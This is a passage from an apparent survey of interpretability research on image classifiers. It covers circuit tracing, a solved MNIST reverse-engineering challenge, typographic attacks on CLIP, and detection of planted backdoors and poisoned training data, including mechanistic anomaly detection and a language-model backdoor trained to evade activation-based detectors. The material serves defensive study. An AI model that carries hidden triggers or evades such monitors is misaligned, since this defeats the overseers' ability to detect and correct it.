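$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

The table shows averages over 1,500 ImageNet pictures and a range of circuit sizes. The first network learned from ImageNet labels, DINOv2 from pictures without labels, and CLIP from captions.

| Circuit made of | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
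|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Features clearly do better than neurons here, but much of the score depends on how noisy the gradients are. Without a correction for this noise, the feature circuits for the first network reached 74.2%, and the neuron circuits only 26.3%. A circuit can also include the error term, so a high score doesn't mean that named features account for everything. In the test of necessity, removing the selected features from the first network destroyed 99.6% of the performance by the same measure, but this is less impressive given that removing random features destroyed 78.1%.

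The best evidence that a traced route matters comes from an intervention. Neuhaus and colleagues had found that networks label graffiti "freight car" even when there is no train. In the vision transformer's circuit for one picture of a freight car, features for graffiti, containers and wheels fed a freight-car feature. For each of seven classes with a known spurious cue, researchers ablated one feature for the cue, found from a single picture. The average AUC for telling pictures of the object from pictures of the cue alone rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A correction based on all the training pictures of each class reached an AUC of 0.917.

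This links the graffiti feature to the mistake, but graffiti may still be one part of a single route that also uses the wheels and the container. Comparing the circuits of freight cars with and without graffiti would be a first step in testing this. In general, two pictures of the same class had more similar circuits in later layers than in earlier ones. This could be because several routes merge, or because a single route starts from pictures with different colours and textures.

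*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* simplifies its circuits by averaging each feature over all patches and skipping over the attention heads and MLPs. The circuits can show that a wheel feature in one layer affects a freight-car feature in the next, but not which head or MLP carried the effect or where in the image it happened.

A transcoder models an MLP directly by predicting its output from its input, using a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs in CLIP with cross-layer transcoders in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* With ViT-B/32, a version that cuts pictures into larger patches, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes stayed at about 80% when transcoders replaced the MLPs for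 the class token only, but fell from 80.4% to 68.9% when they replaced the MLPs for every patch in every layer. Errors from one layer enter the next and accumulate. Connections traced through this full replacement therefore belong to a noticeably worse classifier, and the attention heads remain unexplained.

### Are single neurons good enough after all?

Research on language models has recently weakened the case for replacing neurons. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at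 once.

It is unclear how far this applies to image classifiers. The low scores of the neuron circuits in the vision transformers seem to contradict it, but those "neurons" are apparently the individual numbers in the residual stream. Components can add to this stream in any direction, so there is little reason for a single number in it to be meaningful on its own. Units whose values are taken after a cutoff at zero, such as those in a ResNet, are a better comparison, and only a minority of those that Dreyer and colleagues examined looked clearly mixed.

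A neuron can also represent two features across a dataset but only one of them in any given picture. If this is usual, tracing one picture at a time can work without a dictionary, because the neuron's inputs show which feature is active. Averaging over a class would still combine the two.

### Removing connections one at a time

Żukowska and colleagues search for connections in the original network, without a dictionary. Their method, Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), adapts a procedure from research on language models. Vi-CD treats a vision transformer as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the class scores. All nodes share the residual stream, so each one connects to every later one. ViT-Base has more than 11,000 of these connections. Treating the twelve heads of a block as a single receiver, but still as separate senders, reduces the number to about 2,000.

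The search for a class such as "zebra" has four steps:

1. Take 128 photographs of zebras that the network labels correctly.
2. Make a version of each photograph without the zebra. One program marks the outline of the animal, and another fills the gap with plausible background, which is called inpainting.
3. Run the network on both versions and record what every node adds to the residual stream.
4. Go through the connections one by one, replacing what each carries with its value from the version without a zebra. If this changes the zebra score by less than a set threshold, remove the connection for good and test the next one on what remains.

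A node $v$ therefore receives a mixture of the photograph $x$ and its inpainted version $\tilde{x}$:

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u \to v} \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

The sum runs over all earlier nodes $u$, $r_u$ is what node $u$ adds, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 if not. To test the whole circuit, $r_u(x)$ must be what $u$ adds when its own inputs are patched the same way. Otherwise, the intact output of the last few nodes would restore the label by itself, and every earlier connection would look unnecessary.

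On ViT-Base, Vi-CD kept fewer than 10% of the connections, about 200, and still had nearly perfect accuracy on the class. The best alternative, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. Random circuits of the same size did badly. Vi-CD takes more computing time because it has to test every connection at least once.

The number of classes in this comparison is unclear, because the main text describes circuits for every ImageNet class, while the appendix describes ten easily distinguished classes and lists thresholds for twenty. As in the tests of Certified Circuits, accuracy was measured only on pictures of the target class. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this limitation with an experiment in which they merged the circuits of two classes and found that the merged circuit could tell the two apart.

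The nodes are also large. An MLP with 3,072 units counts as one node, and a connection from it carries everything the MLP adds to the residual stream. Two pictures could therefore have the same circuit even if the model reaches their label through different units of the same MLPs.

### A search that cannot see the background

Inpainting removes the zebra but keeps the grassland, and this determines what the search can find. Take a tagged horse in the toy classifier. The version without the horse still has the tag, so the tag unit has the same activation in both versions:

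| Connections in the circuit | From shape | From tag | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and tag | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Tag | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the tag's connection replaces its value of 2 with another 2, so the search always discards that connection. The remaining circuit reproduces the full score of 3 and looks complete, although much of that score comes from the discarded connection. Even a circuit with no connections keeps the label "horse".

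Żukowska and colleagues point out that background connections carry no difference during patching, and they regard this as an advantage because it directs the search towards the object. This is reasonable for studying how a network recognizes zebras, but it means that the method, in this form, can't be used to search for spurious routes. For the tench, one of their classes, the inpainting removes the fish and leaves the angler, so the search would discard any connection that carries only information about anglers. Inpainting the angler and keeping the fish would reverse this, but researchers would first have to suspect that the angler mattered.

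Random circuits received the same backgrounds and performed poorly, so the background alone was usually not enough to produce the label. It may still have been enough for some pictures, and it may have helped with many.

### Why repeated searches disagree

For each class, Żukowska and colleagues ran the search 20 times with different samples of 128 pictures. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8. If both circuits have 200 connections, an overlap of 0.6 means they share 150 and each has 50 of its own. A core set of connections appeared in almost every run, while connections from attention heads varied the most.

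They interpret the variation as real redundancy, where several overlapping circuits can do the same job, and suggest thinking of a distribution of circuits instead of a single correct one. Redundancy would produce such variation. In the earlier example, either a horse's head or its legs could activate the shape unit. A search that tests the head first removes it, because the legs are enough, and then has to keep the legs. If a slightly different sample pushes the head's effect just above the threshold, the search keeps the head and removes the legs instead.

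But an unstable search would produce similar variation even without redundancy. Many connections probably have effects close to the threshold, so a new sample moves some of them across it. The appendix describes how small differences in selection can "propagate and compound", because each removal changes the network on which the search tests the next connection. Overlap also increased steadily as the samples grew from 8 pictures to 128, which is consistent with sampling noise.

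The increase would also fit an explanation that matters more for finding routes, which is that some of the variation between circuits could reflect variation between pictures. If 5% of the pictures in a class depend on a different part of the object, a sample of 128 usually contains between 4 and 9 of them. The connections those pictures depend on may pass the threshold in one run and fail in another, because the search averages over the sample.

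Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would compare two circuits for the same class and remove the connections unique to each from the full network. If those connections are redundant, the network should still recognize the class without either set but fail without both. If they are merely close to the threshold, removing both sets should do little harm. The second experiment would run the search separately on groups of similar pictures to test whether the class has several routes. Żukowska and colleagues report neither experiment, so their evidence shows that circuits vary but not that the network has spare ones.

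### The word and the object

Vi-CD's most useful result concerns typographic attacks on CLIP. CLIP can reach a label by reading a word as well as by recognizing an object, so writing "espresso" across an unrelated photograph can often make it output that label. To find the connections behind these attacks, Żukowska and colleagues changed what the search compares, using the photograph with the word as $x$ and the same photograph without it as $\tilde{x}$, so that only the text differed.

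They then tried to block the attack at the nodes that send information along these connections. For each node they calculated the average change $v$ that the text causes in its output $h$. While the network runs, they subtract the part of the output that points in this direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\, \max(0, c)\, v, \qquad c = \frac{\langle h, v \rangle}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the whole text component, and a negative $c$ leaves the output alone. The table shows averages over 13 words that had worked well as attacks:

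| Placement of the text | Attacks that succeed | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each attack so that success would fall by about 90%, so the size of that fall is less informative than the accompanying loss of ordinary accuracy. That loss was just over one percentage point for text on the picture and about seven points for text along the border. The same intervention on connections outside the circuit did not reduce the attacks' success until it had badly damaged the network, which is evidence that the circuit is not an arbitrary part of the network.

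Control circuits made of random connections did better in another experiment, which used ordinary class circuits for weapons. The network had to match pictures with captions, some altered to include words such as "rifle". The intact network chose an altered caption in 11.7% of cases. Blocking the weapon directions in the assault rifle circuit reduced this to 5.2%, but doing the same with random connections also reduced it, to 9.1%.

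Both experiments support the choice of nodes more than the choice of connections, because the subtraction changes a node's output for every later node that receives it, including those the circuit does not connect to that node. Patching only the selected connections would test the choice of connections more directly.

"Zebra" and "church" were among the attack words, and Żukowska and colleagues also list settings for ordinary circuits for both classes in the same CLIP network. They could therefore compare a circuit for recognizing a zebra with one for reading the word "zebra", and see where the two join before producing that label.

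## A small digit classifier with two routes to one label, worked out in full

In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) found two routes to one label in a small convolutional network and tested both with interventions. The network came from a public challenge by Stephen Casper. He had made up a rule that sorts pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, trained the network on the resulting labels, and released it without the rule, which entrants had to recover from the network.

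### A rule that only Casper knew

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The rule put about half of them in class 1 and the rest in class 0. The class names don't refer to digits, so a picture of any digit can belong to either class. Casper disclosed that the rule could be described in one sentence and that the network labelled 95.58% of the test pictures correctly. Casper also gave a picture of a handwritten "1" as a clue.

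A hidden rule makes a good test because the solvers can't pick a task that suits their methods. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper complains that much of the field's progress has come from hand-picked networks and tasks. A hidden rule also gives researchers a known answer to check against, which they rarely have for a real classifier. But a network can produce nearly the same labels as the rule by some other computation, so Casper asked for evidence of how the network worked as well as for the rule.

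### A V-shaped plot

The network has two convolutional layers, followed by a layer of 200 hidden units and then the two class scores. Only the difference between the scores affects the label, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn subtracted one class's output weights from the other's. This gave each hidden unit a single weight for class 1 against class 0.

Next they applied PCA to the activations of the 200 units. The first two components accounted for roughly 90% of the variation. When they plotted the pictures on these two components, the points lay along two straight lines that met in a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 on the two arms.

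This already strongly suggests that class 1 has two routes. PCA was much more useful here than on the toy horse classifier, where it kept the grass and discarded the difference between shape and tag. The digit network had only these two classes to separate, so training put little pressure on its last hidden layer to represent anything else. An ImageNet network has to separate 998 other classes using the same layer.

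To find out what the arms meant, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn generated pictures that produced the strongest activation along each arm, but these were hard to read. Pictures generated in the same way for each of the 200 units were easier to read. Many showed either the shape of a "1" or its negative, and the two kinds of unit matched the two arms. All the units that mattered raised the score for class 1 when active, and none favoured class 0, which suggested that class 0 was the default.

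On the plot, the clue was the picture furthest out on the right arm. The furthest picture on the left arm was a "0", which didn't help. But when they inverted the clue, swapping bright and dark, and ran the result through the network, it lay exactly in the direction of the left arm.

### The rule as a formula

The remaining problem was to find a precise measure of similarity. They tried several, checking whether each one separated the two classes cleanly and how closely it tracked a picture's position along the V. The second check was useful because it gave a continuous measure of how good a guess was. The best measure multiplies the picture by the clue minus 0.5, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results:

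$$s = \sum_i x_i\,(c_i - 0.5)$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of a pixel in the picture, from 0 to 255, and $c_i$ is the brightness of the same pixel in the clue, from 0 to 1. A picture belongs to class 0 if

$$-17305 < s < -7762$$

and to class 1 otherwise. Of about 60,000 pictures, some 17,000 lie above this range, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it.

A grid of 3 by 3 pixels shows how the formula works. Let the clue be a white vertical line down the middle column. Each white pixel in a picture then adds 127.5 if it lies on the line and subtracts 127.5 if it lies elsewhere. With only nine pixels the thresholds have to be smaller, so let class 0 be the range from −400 to −100:

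| Picture | White pixels on the line | White pixels elsewhere | Score $s$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical line (the clue) | 3 | 0 | 382.5 | 1 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Horizontal line | 1 | 2 | −127.5 | 0 |
| "7" | 1 | 4 | −382.5 | 0 |
| "0" | 2 | 6 | −510 | 1 |
| Inverse of the clue | 0 | 6 | −765 | 1 |

The "0" and the vertical line are in the same class for opposite reasons. A single unit that adds up weighted pixels and cuts off at zero can't detect both, because it responds at only one end of the scale. The network needs at least two, which in idealised form are

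$$A = \max(0,\ s + 7762), \qquad B = \max(0,\ -17305 - s)$$

A picture with a score of −5,000 gives $A = 2762$ and $B = 0$, and one with a score of −20,000 gives $A = 0$ and $B = 2695$, so both are in class 1. At −12,000 both units are off and the picture is in class 0. When $A$ is plotted against $B$, every picture falls on one of two lines that meet at the origin, forming the V found with PCA.

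The names "similar to a 1" and "similar to an inverted 1" can mislead, because both routes depend partly on how thin or thick the writing is. The blank picture looks nothing like a "1", but it falls in class 1 on the same side as the clue. The full-size formula has the same property. A white pixel can lower the score by at most 127.5, so a picture with less total brightness than 61 white pixels can't get down to −7762 and belongs to class 1 whatever digit it shows. To fall below −17305, a picture needs at least as much brightness as 136 white pixels. Someone who looked only at the generated pictures could easily miss the effect of thickness.

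Casper's actual rule uses a different measure. It takes the L1 distance between the picture and the clue, which is the sum of the differences in brightness over all pixels. Pictures at a small or large distance are in class 1, and those at a medium distance are in class 0. This is nearly the same rule. With brightness from 0 to 1 in both pictures, the distance is

$$\sum_i \left|\frac{x_i}{255} - c_i\right| = \sum_i c_i - \frac{2s}{255}$$

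wherever the pixel in at least one of the two pictures is pure black or pure white. The first sum on the right is the same for every picture, so a medium distance means a medium score. The two rules differ only where both pictures are grey, mostly at the edges of the pen strokes.

### Switching off one route at a time

So far, the evidence that the network used two groups of detectors has come from looking at activations, weights and generated pictures. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the 200 units into 48 that detect similarity to the clue, 31 that detect similarity to its inverse and 121 that are inactive, and then intervened on them.

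They first tried zero ablation, and it failed. Even when a picture did not excite the inverse detectors, these units made a negative contribution to the score difference. Setting them to zero removed that contribution and pushed almost every picture into class 1, which could be misread as evidence that the inverse detectors work against class 1. The researchers instead replaced each unit's activation with its lowest value across the dataset, which is what the unit outputs when it detects nothing.

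With this change, the results were clear. They divided the pictures into those more like the clue and those more like its inverse. On the first set, ablating the clue detectors reduced agreement with the intact network's labels to 50%, while ablating the inverse detectors had almost no effect. On the second set, the effects were reversed. Ablating both groups destroyed performance on both sets.

About half the pictures on each side are in class 0, so 50% is the result we would expect if every class 1 picture lost its label and every class 0 picture kept it.

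The ski resort experiment lacked this test. Researchers there removed the most important units together, so they could not tell how many routes those units served. The test works unusually well here because no picture can be very close to both the clue and its inverse, so no digit has a second route to its label. A photo of a horse with a tag does have two routes, and it keeps its label when either one is removed.

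The last test was causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between any pictures that the explanation treats as interchangeable. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn made all of these swaps at once:

- Each inactive unit got its activation from a random picture.
- For a picture with a score above −7762, each clue detector got its activation from another picture with nearly the same score. For any other picture, it got its activation from a random picture with a score below −7762.
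- The inverse detectors followed the same procedure at the other end of the scale, with −17305 as the boundary.

The tolerance for "nearly the same" ranged from 0.01% to 10%. At tolerances up to about 1%, 93% to 94% of the labels stayed the same, and at larger tolerances fewer did. Two random pictures have the same label about half the time, so the explanation covers 86% to 88% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, which is a very good result for such a demanding test.

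### How much the solution explains

The formula gives the same label as the network for 96.2% of the pictures. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn think the network's own errors plausibly account for the rest, and its accuracy supports this view. The network is right on only 95.6% of test pictures, so even Casper's exact rule would agree with it no more often than that. This is a good reason to accept the formula as the rule, but the formula is still an incomplete explanation of the network, because the network's mistakes are part of its behaviour and the formula does not predict them. Many of these mistakes may be on pictures close to one of the thresholds, where a slight error in measuring similarity changes the label.

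The explanation also starts late in the network, with what the 200 hidden units respond to and how they determine the label. It does not cover how the convolutional layers compute the similarity. Causal scrubbing swapped activations only among those 200 units, so it could not test the earlier layers.

Casper regretted giving the clue, because it allowed one person to find the rule by playing with the network, without looking inside. Casper is still confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it, and this seems right for much of the solution. The V and the two kinds of unit were visible before they used the clue, and the clue was the most extreme picture on its arm of the V, where they would naturally have looked. The inverse would have been harder to guess, since an inverted "1" is not a digit and does not occur in the data.

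Casper called the result "a clear win" for mechanistic interpretability and found the causal scrubbing the most compelling evidence. Several other people had attempted one or both of Casper's challenges and got stuck, and Casper had expected the challenges to go unsolved for longer. The only person to comment on the solution was impressed that PCA and looking at activations had been enough.

Casper's second challenge used a small transformer that sorts pairs of whole numbers into two classes. In their post on it, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explain how the network assigns labels but do not recover the intended rule. They argue that nobody could recover that rule from the network, because the network had not learned it. According to Casper, the transformer seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby ones. The digit classifier was a fortunate case because it had learned something close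 to its intended rule, in a form people could recognize.

Casper also described both challenges as "completely toy" and wanted future ones to use realistic networks. A commenter objected that toy problems are accessible, need few resources, isolate one difficulty at a time, and give immature methods a place to develop. Casper replied that toy problems and hand-picked tasks had helped make the field relatively unproductive. Both could be right, since this solution is good evidence that the methods can work, but not that they will work on ImageNet. Small puzzles have remained popular, and Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* was still offering new networks to reverse-engineer in 2026.

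Casper's rule is easier to explain than ordinary digit recognition because it compares every picture with a single template. In the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they knew of no mechanistic account of how even very simple networks with a hidden layer recognize digits. They had applied dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, to small digit classifiers and often found several features for one digit, each for a slightly different way of writing it. Each feature raised the score of its own digit, so they could be separate routes to one label. But Jermyn and colleagues could not tell whether the network used these features or whether they were just clusters of similar pictures.

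The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets a much stricter standard in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks. ARC wants an explanation to yield an estimate of a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. The largest network that ARC more or less understands in this sense has 32 parameters. Its researchers have not yet explained a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, although they worked out what several of its 16 hidden units compute. The digit classifier has 80,000 weights leading into its 200 hidden units alone, and every percentage in its solution comes from running it on pictures.

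## Classes with a planted cue as tests of interpretability methods

Casper's digit challenge had a known correct answer, and researchers can create one for an ordinary class like "horse" by planting a second route to the label. They alter some training pictures so that a chosen cue goes with a chosen label, train the network, and check that the cue alone produces the label. They then test whether an interpretability method, or a person using it, finds the cue. The red and blue patches on cats and dogs were a small test of this kind.

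### Clustering a backdoored class

Planting a backdoor in an image classifier gives it a second route to a class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) did this to a network that reads traffic signs in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They added pictures of stop signs with a sticky note to the training set and labelled them "speed limit". The network still read ordinary signs correctly, but it now had two routes to "speed limit", one for real speed limit signs and one for stop signs with a note.

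Activation clustering, their method for finding the altered ("poisoned") pictures, has five steps:

1. Train the network on the whole collection, including any poisoned pictures.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training picture, and sort the pictures by label.
3. Shorten each list of activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of each other. It worked better here than PCA.
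4. Use k-means to divide the pictures with each label into two groups.
5. Decide whether one of the two groups is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two groups whether or not anyone has poisoned the class. Chen and colleagues tried three checks. The simplest compares the sizes of the two groups. Clean classes split between 47:53 and 30:70, while a class with 15% poisoned pictures split 15:85. The silhouette score was less reliable, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. They preferred to train a new network without the suspicious group and see how it labels those pictures. The new network should still label most real speed limit signs as speed limits, but not most stop signs with notes on them.

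They also poisoned every class of MNIST digits by adding pictures of the preceding digit with a small pattern in the corner. When 10% of each class was poisoned, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the pictures as clean or poisoned, while clustering the raw pixels correctly sorted 58.6%. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since labeling every picture clean would be 90% accurate. The F1 score, which falls when a method misses poisoned pictures or flags clean ones, was 99.96% for activations and 15.8% for pixels. On the traffic signs, activation clustering made no mistakes.

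These results are excellent, but the clusters may mostly reflect the difference between stop signs and speed limit signs, with little effect from the sticky note. Chen and colleagues suggest that poisoned pictures stand out because they still resemble their original class. Tagged horse pictures wouldn't stand out in this way, because they show horses like the rest of their class.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The method again sorted 99.9% of the pictures correctly. But the 7s, 8s and 9s separated much less clearly, probably because the network never had to tell them apart. This is discouraging for anyone looking for natural routes within a class, since a 7 and an 8 have quite different shapes.

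Backdoors can also arise without anyone planting them, when a normally trained network happens to respond strongly to some pattern. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to such cases. Silhouette scores overlapped between sets with and without triggered pictures, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered pictures. Researchers have since built planted backdoors whose activations do not separate into clusters, according to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026).

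### Flagging an output reached for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection only has to flag an output that the network reached in an unusual way. This is a more modest goal than finding and describing every route to an output, because nobody has to be able to describe the unusual one.

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC wants to tell these cases apart even though the predicted picture is the same.

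More generally, ARC starts with a number $f(x)$ that the network computes and a collection $D$ of inputs on which it behaves normally. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[f]$$

comes from the reasons that make $f$ vary within $D$. In the toy horse classifier, let $f$ be the horse score and let half the pictures in $D$ show an untagged horse and half an empty lawn. The scores are 1 and −1, with an average of 0, and the shape unit explains all the variation. A picture with only a tag scores 1, and the shape unit explains none of that deviation. A tagged horse scores 3, of which the shape unit explains 1.

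This differs from looking for strange pictures, because a classifier may label a horse in an odd place for the normal reason and an ordinary-looking photograph for an abnormal one. The difficulty is defining a "reason" precisely enough for a computer to check. ARC had no adequate definition when it proposed the problem, though it named causal scrubbing as a possible source of one.

ARC recommends backdoors as a first test because they provide two clearly different mechanisms and make it easy to see whether a detector works. It expects this task to be far easier than examining a network for a backdoor without seeing a triggered input. A harder test uses outputs that a network naturally reaches in more than one way. For example, a language model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may answer "yes" because it represents the first as true or because it represents the second as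 true. Similarly, the toy classifier can reach its prediction from either the shape or the tag.

The research group EleutherAI tested detectors on language models using attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching. None of these detectors consistently beat simpler ones that used only activations. Detectors did better when they evaluated a whole batch of inputs together. The group also found that adversarial images were fairly easy to detect in image classifiers with standard techniques, but it did not check whether an attacker could fool the detectors.

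The "quirky" test models followed different rules depending on whether the context included a character called Alice or one called Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report that detectors could separate the two contexts very well on some tasks, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, although both were trained to be quirky in the same way. The distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob explained most of the difference in performance. This is worrying because the detectors may have responded to how differently a model represents the two names rather than how differently it computes its answers.

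### Jiggling the weights

Keenan and colleagues use the network's losses instead of its activations. They start with a small trusted set of pictures that the network is known to process normally. They then make many small random changes to the network's weights. After each change, they record the loss (how far the output is from the label) for every trusted picture and for the new picture. The new picture has no known label, so they use the one the network gave it. If two pictures depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together.

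One version of their score averages these correlations within each class of the trusted set and takes the highest average:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_c \; \frac{1}{|T_c|} \sum_{z \in T_c} \text{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

Here $T_c$ contains the trusted pictures of class $c$, $\ell$ is the loss, $w$ is the changing weights and $\hat{y}$ is the label the network predicts. A low score marks the picture as suspicious.

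In the toy classifier, suppose we change the three output weights independently by small amounts of the same typical size, and compare each picture with a trusted horse that has no tag and no grass:

| New picture | Activations (shape, tag, grass) | Correlation with the trusted horse |
|---|---|---|
| Another untagged horse | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Tagged horse | (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Tag only | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
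| Horse on very bright grass | (1, 0, 5) | 0.20 |

The method does well on the first three pictures and would flag the tag-only picture. But it would also flag the horse on bright grass, even though that picture reaches its label in exactly the same way as the trusted horse. The grass weight is 0 in the real classifier, but a small change to it moves this picture's score five times as much as an equal change to the shape weight. So the method is less independent of activations than it seems, and the trusted set needs to include horses on grass. Keenan and colleagues found that pictures from an unfamiliar collection also stand out. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show whether the network processed the pictures in an unusual way or the pictures themselves were just unusual.

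Their main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks. It covered seven attacks and four collections of small pictures, in 25 combinations. They measured success with the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{clean}}) + 1}{2}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean pictures. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1 against an attack that always works.

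| Method | 5% of training pictures poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier defence | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| New method, judging one picture at a time | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| New method, comparing all test pictures with each other | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The large improvement at 5% comes from a variant that also takes account of how strongly the losses move. The version in the formula averaged 0.91. At 0.1%, the method is only slightly better than doing nothing. This may be partly due to how the rating is calculated, because a backdoor that works on only 40% of pictures limits even a perfect defence to 0.7. All the figures are somewhat optimistic, since Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold where it gave the highest rating. A real user couldn't do this because they wouldn't know which pictures were poisoned.

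On language models, the detector's AUC was above 0.98 for every backdoor, including one in a model that had been trained to hide it from activation-based detectors. The approach can therefore work, despite EleutherAI's disappointing results. But a backdoor is a sharply defined second mechanism, and the detector needs a trusted set of pictures that get their labels for the right reasons. For a natural cue such as the angler in tench pictures, choosing that set would require already knowing about the angler.

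### Explanations in the hands of people

An interpretability method can detect a cue without helping anyone notice it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting cues in the training images of networks that classify hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background that always appeared with one class.

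They first checked that the network had learned the cue by adding it to pictures the network assigned to other classes and counting how many moved to the planted class. They classified a network as spurious if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class. This test shows that the cue is sufficient for the label, which many studies of natural cues never establish.

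Four kinds of pixel map then had to show the cue. When the researchers knew about the tag and put it in the picture, the maps mostly highlighted it. They did much worse with the blurred background, which has no distinct outline. But the maps also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images:

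| Dog breeds, picture with a tag | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Network that ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

With the simplest method, the tag was brighter on the map for the network that ignored it than on the map for the network that used it. Anyone who takes a bright tag as proof that a network uses the tag as a second route to its prediction could therefore easily pick the wrong network.

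Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge a dog classifier with the help of an explanation. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants learned in advance that the network might rely on a spurious cue, and the rest did not. Each participant saw one or more of these:

- pixel maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of a picture;
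- TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user has defined with example pictures;
- the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction;
- only the network's predictions, as a control.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Spurious network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, warned |
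|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious network. The explanations helped a little, since people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated it one point below the normal network, while the control group rated the two equally. But their rating of 3 means indifference, and a hospital would need a clearer answer. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the network. TCAV has an advantage here because it can test for a tag directly, but someone first has to think of doing so.

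This fits the failures of explanation methods better than their famous successes. SpRAy, for example, led researchers to a cue they had not suspected, the sky-coloured padding in aeroplane pictures. However, SpRAy groups the maps of a whole class, whereas Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that explain single pictures or concepts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputed how general the negative result is. It proposed another way to compare explanations from networks with and without a spurious cue, and argued that some explanations may reveal an unknown cue. However, a person might not notice a difference between two sets of explanations that a computer can detect.

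### Twelve trojans and four secret ones

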